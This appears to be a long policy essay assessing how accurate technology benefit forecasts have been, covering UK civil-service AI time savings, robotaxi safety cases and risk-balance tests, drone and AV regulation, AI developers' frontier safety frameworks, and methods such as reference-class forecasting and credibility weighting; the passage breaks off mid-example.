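Government Digital Service's *The Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) had earlier estimated that moving services online could save £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year. The closest part of the new estimate is the £4 billion from moving services online, so after 12 years of digitisation the estimated remaining saving was more than twice the original total. Inflation and a wider scope may explain some of the increase. But the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 cross-government digital strategies in 25 years, all with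 similar aims, which is a good reason to doubt that "full potential" is close.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

Most of the £45 billion depends on saving staff time, and the government has tested one way of doing that. In late 2024 it gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for documents, email and meetings. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. These were the users' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed that people can believe AI has saved them time when it has slowed them down. But suppose that the figure is right, that every civil servant saves as much, and that each one costs £60,000 a year, an invented round number:

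> 26 minutes ÷ 444 minutes in a 7.4-hour day = 5.9 percent
>
> 500,000 civil servants × 5.9% = 29,500 full-time jobs
>
> 29,500 × £60,000 = £1.8 billion a year

That is about a twentieth of the £36 billion that ministers expect from routine tasks. If all of Britain's roughly six million public employees saved 26 minutes a day, the time would be worth only about £21 billion. Reaching £36 billion would take software that does whole jobs, such as processing a benefit claim. Such software may well be possible, but the Copilot trial does not show that it is.

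Even the £1.8 billion would not automatically reduce anyone's budget. Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes together save one working day. To turn that into money, a manager would have to remove one post and share its duties among the other 16, which is practical only if they do similar work. The department may not get more done either. If an official drafts a briefing half an hour faster but then waits three days for approval, the minister receives it at almost the same time as before.

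The Department for Business and Trade looked for such gains in its own Copilot pilot and found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. It had collected little data, so this is only weak evidence that there were no gains. As in Denmark, staff may have used the time for other tasks, some of them worth doing. A caseworker who answers more letters shortens the queue, which benefits the public but gives the Treasury no money to spend. KPMG's forecast for driverless cars also counted saved time as money.

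### The productivity J-curve

There is a serious argument that all of this evidence comes too early. A company that adopts a major new technology first has to train people and redesign its work. Statisticians count the cost of that effort but mostly don't count the improved organisation as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises, in the shape of a J. Suppose that a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output. Five of them spend a year reorganising the work, while AI makes the other 95 slightly more productive. A few years later, the reorganisation is finished and everyone produces 10 percent more:

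> during the change: 95 × 1.03 = 97.9 units
>
> afterwards: 100 × 1.10 = 110 units

Anyone who measured the company's productivity in the first year would conclude that AI had lowered it. Humlum and Vestergaard found some signs of this stage in Denmark, where about 26 percent of the new AI-related tasks consisted of fitting AI into the workplace.

History gives the argument some support. Hatzius and colleagues found that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer each began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted them. Growth then rose by around 1.5 points a year for a decade. Sceptics have also been wrong before. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet would prove to have had no more economic impact than the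 fax machine. America was already in a productivity boom driven by information technology, and his forecast proved far too low.

But electric motors and computers are famous because they succeeded. Many other technologies started disappointingly and never recovered, and their early figures would look much the same. The two precedents also don't fit Goldman's schedule very well. A twenty-year lag from the launch of ChatGPT would end in 2042, 15 years later than Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts a measurable effect. Hatzius and colleagues did have a reason to expect faster adoption, since anyone can use a chatbot without learning special commands.

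Forecasters can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing result unless they say when the rise should come. Goldman has given dates, but it predicts only 0.1 percentage points of extra growth in 2027, which ordinary revisions to GDP could hide. The 0.4 points it predicts for 2034 would be easier to detect, particularly if growth had been picking up for several years in the industries that use AI most.

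## How benefit forecasts enter safety cases, laws and spending decisions

A regulator deciding whether to allow a robotaxi fleet on the road needs a forecast of its effect per use, such as injuries per mile. Politicians promoting driverless cars in general usually cite national totals of lives, jobs or money, which also depend on adoption. Engineers examine the per-mile forecasts closely and often check them after release. Hardly anyone is required to check the national totals, although forecasts of driverless car adoption have had much larger errors than the per-mile forecasts.

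### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo's safety team, reports that other industries adopted safety cases long before carmakers did, often after disasters.

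A much simplified case for a robotaxi service might look like this:

> claim: the taxis are safe enough to carry passengers in this city
>
> argument: they will injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, and the known faults that remain are rare and minor
>
> evidence: test miles, simulated crashes, police records of human crashes, reviews of the software

A safety case can contain a benefit forecast in the threshold it sets for safety. The developer of the self-driving taxis could have promised a fixed maximum number of injuries per million miles, but it chose "fewer than human drivers". Its claim that the taxis are safe is therefore also a claim that they will bring some benefit.

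The comparison with human drivers is also a forecast if the developer makes it before launch, because it relies on simulations and supervised test miles instead of data from the real service. Advocates sometimes skip the comparison and rely on the share of crashes that involve human error, which doesn't measure how many crashes driverless cars would prevent. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, still introduced the safety promise of driverless cars by putting that share at 94 percent.

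Developers can also use expected benefits to justify the risks that remain. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, for example by stopping in the way. Nobody definitively showed that they had harmed anyone, but a delayed fire engine is clearly a risk. A developer might argue that the crashes its cars prevent matter more. ISO 26262, the carmakers' main safety standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition leaves open whether the developer's argument is a good one.

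One way to limit such trade-offs is to address average risk and individual faults separately. In *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Adler and colleagues propose a safety case with two main claims. The developer must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the system meets a numerical risk target. It must also show that the risk from AI failures is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would take effort out of proportion to the gain. Even if a system had an excellent crash rate, its developer would still have to correct an easily fixed fault.

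Developers write their own safety cases, so they may include only the favourable evidence, a concern that Favarò and colleagues acknowledge. To address it, Waymo has one team write the case, others run the tests and a further reviewer look for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

### Positive risk balance

The best-known threshold comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the German transport ministry appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules. The second allows regulators to license automated driving only if the technology "promises" to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance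 of risks.

The word "promises" makes the test a forecast, since a regulator has to apply it before the cars are in wide use. The commission did not say how sure the regulator must be. In its simplest form, the test is:

> system's harm per mile ÷ human drivers' harm per mile on the same roads < 1

Because nobody knows either rate exactly, a more careful version adds a level of confidence:

> probability that the ratio is below 1 ≥ 95 percent

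An invented example shows how much difference this makes. A company's cars have had three injury crashes in 2 million miles, over which human drivers would have had six. As with Waymo's three serious crashes, the 95 percent interval for the count runs from 0.6 to 8.8:

> best estimate: 3 ÷ 6 = half the human rate
>
> plausible range: 0.6 ÷ 6 to 8.8 ÷ 6 = 0.1 to 1.5 times the human rate

The best estimate favours release, but the cars could plausibly injure people 50 percent more often than human drivers. If every crash rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is about a 15 percent chance that the cars are worse than human drivers, so they fail a test that requires 95 percent confidence. If they went on to have 30 crashes in 20 million miles, the range of plausible rates would narrow to 0.34 to 0.71 times the human rate, and they would pass.

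The company can't collect the other 18 million driverless miles without releasing the cars in some form. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 injury crashes. The best estimate for the driverless cars is 27, but the top of the plausible range is about 79, which is 25 more than for human drivers. A regulator might well accept that uncertainty for a small fleet, especially if it could stop the service early, but it would be much harder to accept for a fleet driving billions of miles.

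The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. If attentive, sober drivers crash half as often as average ones, they would have had 30 crashes over the 20 million miles, as many as the cars did, so the company would fail the test with the same cars and data. *Better Than Whom?*, a Changing Lanes newsletter article, argues that cars that beat the average driver are still worth having everywhere because impaired and distracted driving kills so many people, which is right if the cars replace average drivers.

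### How the German test spread

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) found that the German car industry had adopted positive risk balance as its main guide to acceptable safety, and that it was also the main criterion in Waymo's and Cruise's public messages about safety. Newer standards go beyond average risk. ISO 5083, which covers the design and testing of automated driving, includes risk criteria and monitoring after deployment, according to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, 2026).

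As the test spread, companies and commentators tended to drop the commission's other conditions. The commission's rules also put the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations", forbid those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people, and require manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars after delivery. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually state the test only in terms of deaths, although injuries and the risk to pedestrians matter too.

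American federal regulators have not historically used the test. NHTSA looks for specific defects that pose an unreasonable risk, and can seek a recall when it finds one. A fleet with 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers can still face a recall over how it passes school buses. Koopman points out that a car model with an unusually high crash rate can stay on sale if nobody can trace the crashes to a particular fault.

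### Koopman's objections and the replies

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, is a persistent critic of relying on net risk alone. He originated UL 4600, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. He accepts that driverless cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but thinks they should also have to meet several other conditions.

Koopman argues that a large fall in deaths does not by itself make a system acceptable, because it also matters who gets hurt. He imagines, without expecting it to happen, that every American car becomes driverless overnight and yearly deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. In a milder example from the researcher Noah Goodall, 1,000 fewer car occupants are killed but 100 more pedestrians are. Koopman would therefore forbid any substantial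 increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users.

Waymo has so far answered this objection for its own service. The company claims in Waymo's *New Study* to protect pedestrians and cyclists better than human drivers do, and its study of 56.7 million miles found 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists. A new company has no such record, so it is sensible to impose the condition on it. But a regulator would have to decide in advance which groups to check. Even if the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers for 20 groups, a test with a 5 percent error rate would be expected to flag one group as worse off.

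Incident locations are also hard to interpret. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. The district may bear an unfair share of the risk, but robotaxis also meet more fire engines there because its emergency services are among the busiest in the country.

Koopman's second concern is negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to decades of careful driving, and Koopman and Widen argue that a company shouldn't be able to either. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They want courts to hold a computer driver to the same standard as a human driver and to hold the manufacturer responsible.

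After a Waymo hit a child near a school, NHTSA asked whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given the time and place. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman approves of this question. NHTSA can't answer it using the fleet's average crash rate.

One view is that blame and permission are separate matters, so a court can make Waymo pay for a negligent crash while a regulator lets the service continue because it reduces injuries overall. That seems right for isolated errors but less convincing for software faults that recur across the fleet. Still, suspending the whole fleet after a single error could send passengers back to more dangerous drivers. Koopman concedes that it is hard to say how penalty points should work when thousands of cars have, in effect, the same driver.

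Koopman and Widen also object to counting benefits that nobody has yet shown. If a company releases cars that are more dangerous than human drivers in the hope of improving them, people on the road today bear the risk and people in the future get the benefit. They suggest discounting the benefit both for the delay and for the chance that it never comes. Suppose that a release would cost 10 lives now and promises to save 100 in 15 years, with a 20 percent chance of success:

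> 100 lives × 20% = 20 lives
>
> 20 lives ÷ 1.05¹⁵ = 9.6 lives, discounted at 5 percent a year

After the discount for delay, the promise of 100 lives saved counts for slightly less than the 10 lives lost. Many people would refuse to discount lives merely because they are saved later, and without that discount the promise would count as 20 lives, which still favors release. The objection to relying on promised benefits applies to companies like Uber in 2018, whose test car killed someone long before the company had shown any benefit. It is much weaker against Waymo, whose cars already injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

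A safer vehicle can also hide a worse driver, a problem that Koopman and Widen call risk subsidy. Suppose that new brakes cut crashes by 30 percent and that the driving software then raises them by 20 percent:

> 0.70 × 1.20 = 0.84, or 16 percent fewer crashes than older cars have

A company could truthfully advertise its car as safer than the average car even if its software made the car more dangerous, because the average includes older cars. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with it on than with it off. Comparing a system with human drivers in equally modern cars makes this kind of harm easier to detect. Waymo did almost as well in Swiss Re's comparison with newer cars as in its comparison with all cars.

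Koopman would let companies release imperfect cars, as long as they meet a minimum standard for each kind of harm. But he goes too far in requiring that driverless cars not increase the total risk of travel, even by causing people to travel more. As a reader of his essay replied, extra trips also have value to the people who make them. The older people in the Sacramento chauffeur experiment who could finally go out at night took on some extra risk, but they were hardly worse off overall.

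### Waymo's release criteria and UL 4600

Waymo's published approach includes much of what Koopman wants. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether new software is ready. One is the predicted crash rate at each level of severity, which Waymo compares with a human benchmark, taking into account its confidence in the difference. Others cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Waymo also simulates dangerous situations caused by other road users and compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. The paper describes having to choose between judging averages and judging single events as a "false choice".

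Waymo does not publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria are. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation and an internal safety board decides, without using a formula to combine the twelve results. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, although individual events have blocked releases in the past. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will eventually need to agree on minimum benchmarks.

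The board also decides how widely to release the software. It can limit the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles among cities and introduce the update in stages, while staff check whether the cars perform as predicted. This is a good way to handle an uncertain forecast, because it limits the harm if the forecast is wrong. But Waymo makes the forecast, sets the target and checks the result. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who also work at Waymo, point out that outsiders lack the public mileage data to check it independently.

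According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case must address but sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. Whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means, so two companies could both follow the standard even if one promised to match the average driver and the other promised to be ten times as safe.

The standard is more useful for checking forecasts later. It requires safety performance indicators, which use data from the working fleet to test the assumptions in the safety case. For example, a developer might assume that its cars will fail to give way to an emergency vehicle no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet fails five times in the first 10,000, the assumption is wrong and the developer must act. Indicators can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance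 Indicators* (2024) warns that the method's limits are not well studied, including whether a chosen set of indicators covers the whole case.

### American exemptions

As of mid-2024, companies in the United States did not have to show anyone a safety case before putting a driverless car on the road. Brookings called this the most glaring defect in the system at the time. California asks the manufacturer to state that it "has reasonably determined" that the car is safe. Federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the safety standards.

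A benefit forecast matters more when a vehicle can't meet those standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel, and the company needs an exemption. NHTSA can grant one for up to 2,500 vehicles a year if it finds that the exemption is in the public interest and meets one of several other tests. Two of these are that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, or that the exemption would help develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably reducing safety. NHTSA used the low-emission test in 2020 for its first exemption for a driverless vehicle, a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro. It required Nuro to report on how the vehicles performed, which makes it possible to check their safety, but nobody had to check whether they reduced emissions by replacing car trips.

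The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill drafted in early 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and require companies to prepare a safety case. A 2017 House bill would have required safety assessments but would not have let NHTSA make a vehicle's release depend on its review of them. That power matters more than the document, because without it a company could submit a weak safety case and still release its cars. Koopman and Widen warn that granting many exemptions can amount to deregulation.

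Even 90,000 vehicles a year would not bring the national benefits that advocates cite. If each one drove 60,000 miles a year, an invented but generous figure, then:

> 90,000 × 60,000 = 5.4 billion miles
>
> 5.4 billion ÷ 3.2 trillion = 0.17 percent of American driving

After five years at the limit, the share would still be less than 1 percent. Driverless cars that keep their steering wheels and meet the standards don't count towards the limit, so it doesn't cap overall adoption. But a legislator who supports the bill because driverless cars might save tens of thousands of lives a year is relying on a forecast level of adoption that the bill would do little to bring about.

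### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain wrote two benefit forecasts into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

The first aim is stricter than the German test, because average drivers include drunk and distracted ones. It is also harder to measure, because police record crashes by all kinds of drivers and no one has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers alone. Officials will have to estimate that rate, and as the invented example showed, their estimate could decide whether a company passes.

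The second aim calls for a counterfactual forecast for the whole country. This forecast would cover extra traffic and passengers who switch from buses, which a comparison of crashes per mile leaves out. The aim doesn't explicitly protect each group of road users, although the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, had recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

The Act also requires ministers to monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the principles and to report every year. This is a much clearer duty to check a safety forecast than anything in American federal law. It has not yet been properly tested, because the government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

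The economic case gets less scrutiny, and the annual safety reports do not have to cover it. Ministers promoted the legislation with an estimate that self-driving vehicles could be a £42 billion industry in Britain by 2035, with 38,000 jobs. The estimate measures the industry's size rather than its net benefit, since some of its sales and jobs would replace existing ones. It also depends on a forecast that up to 40 percent of new cars could drive themselves by 2035.

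An impact assessment, the official estimate of a law's costs and benefits, can't do much better for an Act of this kind, because ministers write most of the detailed rules afterwards. Forecasts are easier to check for those later regulations. A 2015 law normally requires new regulations on business to be reviewed within five years to see whether they have met their objectives, unless a minister explains why a review would be inappropriate. The review would be useful only if each regulation came with a dated forecast of adoption.

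### The American drone rule

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of any significant rule and explain why the benefits justify the costs. This requirement applies to Part 108, the FAA's unfinished rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight.

A rule like this can save companies the paperwork of individual waivers, and the FAA can estimate that saving from the number of waivers it already handles. The value of additional deliveries is far less certain, because it depends on how many people order by drone and on what the drones replace. Amazon's target of 500 million deliveries a year is about 230 times its current volume, so an estimate based on company plans would be very different from one based on present use. If the paperwork savings alone exceed the rule's costs, the FAA doesn't need to rely on the delivery forecast.

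Nobody has to compare the estimate with what happened. The closest general duty is to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses, and that review mainly covers whether the rule is still needed and how burdensome it is. Agencies can choose to do more. NHTSA studied stability control years after issuing its rule, and those studies are why people can now judge that forecast.

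### AI developers' frameworks and the EU code

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frameworks that set out when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The companies can't use positive risk balance in its usual form, because they have no equivalent of the human driver to compare a model with. Nobody knows how often people cause catastrophes with a given kind of help, so the frameworks rely mostly on thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

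Expected benefits matter when a company decides how much of the remaining risk to accept. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) commits the company to considering benefits as well as risks when it decides how to develop and release models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) focuses on whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, but it allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. The argument for this is that holding a model back prevents less harm if people can get the same help elsewhere.

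Neither framework specifies how much evidence of benefit is enough. A company could cite a forecast of faster medical research without giving a date, a quantity or a comparison with existing tools. The Swedish screening programme had far more evidence, from a randomised trial, and its possible harms were far smaller. Benefits to a company's customers also do little to justify a risk to people who never use the model, just as making a car safer for its passengers doesn't justify more pedestrian deaths.

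Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to define in advance which levels of severe risk they will accept, with a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must explain that judgement to the EU's AI Office.

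The code does not require evidence of benefit. This avoids relying on unproven promises, but expected benefits could still influence the outcome indirectly, because developers propose their own risk levels and a developer that expects great benefits might set them higher. Signatories must update their risk assessments as they learn more about a model, but they do not have to check whether the benefits they expected occurred.

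## What the cases have in common and how far to discount a forecast

These are seventeen prominent forecasts and their results by December 2026:

| Forecast | Due | Result | Verdict | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: Americans could experience driverless cars within five years | 2017 | 5% of adults had ridden in one by February 2026 | Missed | Adoption |
| Fagnant and Kockelman: driverless cars commonplace | 2022 | Waymo drives 0.006% of US miles | Missed | Adoption |
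| Fagnant and Kockelman: first driverless cars halve crashes | None | 68% fewer at Waymo | Cannot be scored, but too low so far | Effect per use |
| KPMG, 2015: 85% of UK-built cars at level 3 or above | 2025 | Nowhere near | Missed | Adoption |
| NHTSA, 2007: stability control saves 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year once every car has it | None | About 4,300, scaled up from 2015 | Cannot be scored yet | Mostly baseline |
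| Twenty carmakers, 2016: automatic braking on nearly all new cars | 2022 | About 90% | Met | Little error |
| Greenblatt and Saxena: electric taxis emit 87 to 94% less per mile | 2030 | Empty miles add 79% to Waymo's distance | Not yet due | Rebound, so far |
| Bezos, 2013: delivery drones within five years | 2018 | Trial flight in 2016, US service in 2022 | Met for a trial, missed for a service | Adoption |
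| Amazon: 500 million drone deliveries a year | 2030 | 2.2 million a year | Not yet due | Adoption, so far |
| Claesson and colleagues, 2017: drones bring defibrillators 16 minutes 39 seconds before an ambulance | None | 3 minutes 14 seconds when the drone came first; one survivor | Cannot be scored: different area | Effect per use, and the step from minutes to lives |
| Epic: sepsis model has an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | On release, 2018 | 0.63 at Michigan | Missed | Effect per use |
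| Lång and colleagues, 2021: AI cuts interval cancers by 5 to 11% | Trial result, 2026 | 12%, but possibly no cut | Met, imprecisely | None detectable |
| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists, so training should stop | 2021 to 2026 | 10% more US radiologists | Missed as a forecast of replacement | The step from reading images to the whole job |
| Programmers in METR's trial: AI saves 24% of their time | 2025 | 19% more time | Missed | Effect per use |
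| Ryan Greenblatt: AI speeds up AI research 1.15 to 1.3 times | End of 2026 | About 2 times at Anthropic, perhaps 1.3 to 3 | Not yet due, but looks low | Effect per use |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023: AI adds 7% to world output | None | No clear effect yet | Cannot be scored | Unknown |
| UK government, 2025: digitisation worth £45 billion a year | None | Users of one AI tool report saving 26 minutes a day | Cannot be scored | The step from saved time to money |

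Six forecasts missed outright. Three of those were about adoption, and they had by far the largest errors. Waymo's share of American driving is about 1/1,600 of the lowest level Fagnant and Kockelman considered. The programmers expected AI to speed up their work and it slowed them down, but the work still took only 1.6 times as long as they had expected.

Adoption was much easier to predict when it didn't depend on customers' enthusiasm. US law required stability control in every new car, nearly every carmaker had promised to include automatic braking, and Rwanda's government was the main customer for blood drones. Companies that had to win over customers, cities and regulators one at a time all fell behind their forecasts.

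Evidence from real use helped forecasters estimate the effect per use. NHTSA could study crashes of cars that already had stability control, and its forecast came fairly close. Simulations of defibrillator drones and empty taxis were much too favourable. But Epic's forecast was inaccurate even though it had records of 405,000 patient encounters, because those records showed what doctors had already done. Even a large dataset does little to make a forecast accurate if it comes from conditions unlike those in which people will use the system.

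Independent forecasters did not clearly do better than those with a stake in the outcome. Brin, Bezos and Epic all had something to sell. But the economists and machine-learning experts in METR's trial had nothing to gain from optimism, and they overestimated the time savings by more than the programmers did. Waymo has an obvious stake in its own crash figures, but the IIHS study largely supported them. A forecaster's stake is a good reason to look for a second source, but it doesn't indicate how large the error will be.

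### Regulations and large projects

Researchers have checked much larger sets of forecasts in other fields. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared predictions with results for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. It focused on cost but also covered how far each rule had reduced pollution or exposure. Regulators had overestimated the reduction for nine rules and underestimated it for four. Their estimates were about right for ten, usually meaning within 25 percent, and the evidence on the other two was unclear.

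Nine overestimates to four underestimates is only a mild lean towards optimism. If errors in either direction were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 percent of the time. The record also improved after the White House began closer reviews in 1981. Regulators overestimated the reduction for four of the five federal rules from before that year and for five of the 13 later ones.

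The errors have familiar causes. Some reductions fell short because companies didn't comply, which is an error in adoption, or because they had been polluting less than regulators thought, which is an error in the baseline. Some of the equipment worked better than expected. Regulators assumed that scrubbers, which take sulphur dioxide out of power station smoke, would remove 80 to 85 percent of it, and they typically removed about 95 percent. But new technology that regulators had expected to reduce lead exposure in smelters never arrived.

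Harrington and colleagues found that agencies had no duty to make such checks and little incentive to do so, since the results might embarrass them. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) later reviewed studies of 13 major US Environmental Protection Agency rules, but those studies were also about cost.

The best-known evidence on benefits comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. For 786 of them, they could compare the benefits with the forecast:

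| Project type | Projects | Actual benefits as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 20 | 99% |
| Roads | 532 | 96% |
| Bridges | 26 | 96% |
| Power plants | 23 | 94% |
| Dams | 84 | 89% |
| Tunnels | 23 | 81% |
| Rail | 74 | 66% |
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 42% |

Actual benefits averaged 94 percent of forecast overall, or 83 percent if each project type counts equally. Costs ran about 40 percent over estimates on average. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 percent, and that cost-benefit analysis as practised is "worse than worthless".

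Their data don't support a verdict that harsh. For roads, two thirds of the benefit sample, the averages imply an overstatement of only about 29 percent (1.24 ÷ 0.96), although dividing one average by another is a rough check. They also measure benefits by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers, and not by what that use is worth. A railway that disappoints can still be a good investment. Suppose that planners expect £3 of benefits for each £1 spent, and the project then has the average errors for rail:

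> 3 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40 = £1.41 of benefits for each £1 spent

Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that first-year figures are a fair test of a forecast because passengers missing in the first year mostly never arrive later. They cite the Channel Tunnel, where passenger numbers after more than five years were 45 percent of the forecast for the first year.

The sample is also uneven. Flyvbjerg and Bester took every project with usable data and rejected about half of the benefit data as unclear. They think the true errors are larger, because managers of bad projects tend not to release figures. That is plausible, but auditors and journalists may also investigate notorious failures most closely, which would bias the sample the other way. Outsiders can't check because the full database isn't public. Flyvbjerg also helped develop the correction that the paper recommends.

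That correction is official policy in Britain. The government's 2026 Green Book tells officials to reduce expected benefits by the average error in past forecasts by their own organisation or similar ones. Those without such records can use standard percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. For equipment and software projects, these start at an extra 54 percent for time and 200 percent for capital cost. But the guidance has no percentage for benefits, because the Treasury's consultants couldn't find enough data.

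HM Treasury's guidance tells officials to work out how far a project's benefits could fall before it stopped being worthwhile. In an invented example from the Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project has benefits of £3.54 million and costs of £2.96 million, so its benefits could fall by 16 percent before costs exceeded them. That margin is enough to cover the average shortfall for a road but not for a railway. The test is useful even when nobody knows the right discount, because the discount matters only if it could change the decision.

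### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects a new forecast by the errors in old ones. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* calls this taking an "outside view", since it ignores the planners' reasons for thinking that their project is special. The department's planners have had guidance on such adjustments since Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. The method has three steps:

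1. Collect finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Divide each project's result by the forecast that people had when they decided to go ahead. Later revisions don't count, because they didn't influence the decision.
3. Multiply the new forecast by the average or middle ratio for a best estimate, and by low and high ratios for a range.

A forecast of 10 million passengers for a new railway would become 6.6 million.

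The hard part is choosing which past projects to compare a forecast with. A robotaxi company's adoption forecast would need almost no correction if the comparison were with safety devices required by law, but it might need to be cut by 90% or more if the comparison were with new services that had to win their own customers. The new services are more similar to robotaxis, but few of them have both a published forecast and a published result.

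Fagnant and Kockelman informally made this sort of correction when they added five years to Brin's five. Their allowance was bigger than the Treasury's 54 percent, but it was still too small. Amazon needed about nine years to start a drone service that Bezos had suggested would take five at most, an overrun of about 80 percent. The Treasury's percentage covers the time needed to finish a project, and customers may take many more years to adopt the result.

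A planner can earn a smaller correction by removing specific risks. In another Treasury example, a £100 million project starts with a 66 percent allowance, for a total of £166 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a £30 million problem:

> £100 million + £10 million + (£66 million − £30 million) = £146 million

A robotaxi company that already had its permits and a working factory could argue in the same way for a smaller discount, but a new promise from its chief executive would not justify one.

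### Credibility weighting

Once a new system is in use, its own results should gradually replace the record of others. Insurers have a formula for this:

> weight on the new data = n ÷ (n + k)
>
> estimate = weight × new result + (1 − weight) × prior estimate

Here *n* is the amount of new data and *k* is the amount at which the new data and the prior count equally. To find *k*, the insurer divides the random variation within each group by the real variation between groups. *k* is small if cities differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so that a city's own record soon gets a lot of weight, and large if most of the differences are luck.

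The weights that Jang calculated for Waymo imply that *k* is about 56 million miles. Across four cities, the cars averaged 5.59 federally reported crashes per million miles, many of them trivial. Phoenix had 2.90 over 46.6 million miles, and Austin had 10.15 over 7.3 million:

> Phoenix: weight = 46.6 ÷ (46.6 + 56) = 0.45
>
> 0.45 × 2.90 + 0.55 × 5.59 = 4.4 crashes per million miles
>
> Austin: weight = 7.3 ÷ (7.3 + 56) = 0.12
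>
> 0.12 × 10.15 + 0.88 × 5.59 = 6.1 crashes per million miles

Austin's record looks three and a half times as bad as Phoenix's, but after weighting it is only about 1.4 times as bad.

Jang also tested the idea by predicting each city's crashes from the other three. Models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than one that gave every city the same crash rate.

If a software update made half of Phoenix's miles irrelevant, the weight on the city's own record would fall from 45 to 29 percent. The range becomes very wide for a city with no record. Jang's prediction for Boston runs from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. Its midpoint, about 1.2, is well below the rate in each of the four cities that have records, so the width of the range is more informative than the midpoint.

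### A worked example

Suppose that a city has 1,000 injury crashes a year. A robotaxi company forecasts that in five years its cars will do 10 percent of the driving there, with 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers:

> company's forecast: 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 80 crashes prevented a year

All the numbers in this example are invented. The 80 percent comes from the company's first 30 million miles. Other companies' fleets have cut injury crashes by 30 to 70 percent, with an average of 50 percent, and *k* is 60 million miles. Credibility weighting corrects the effect per use:

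> weight on the company's record: 30 ÷ (30 + 60) = 1/3
>
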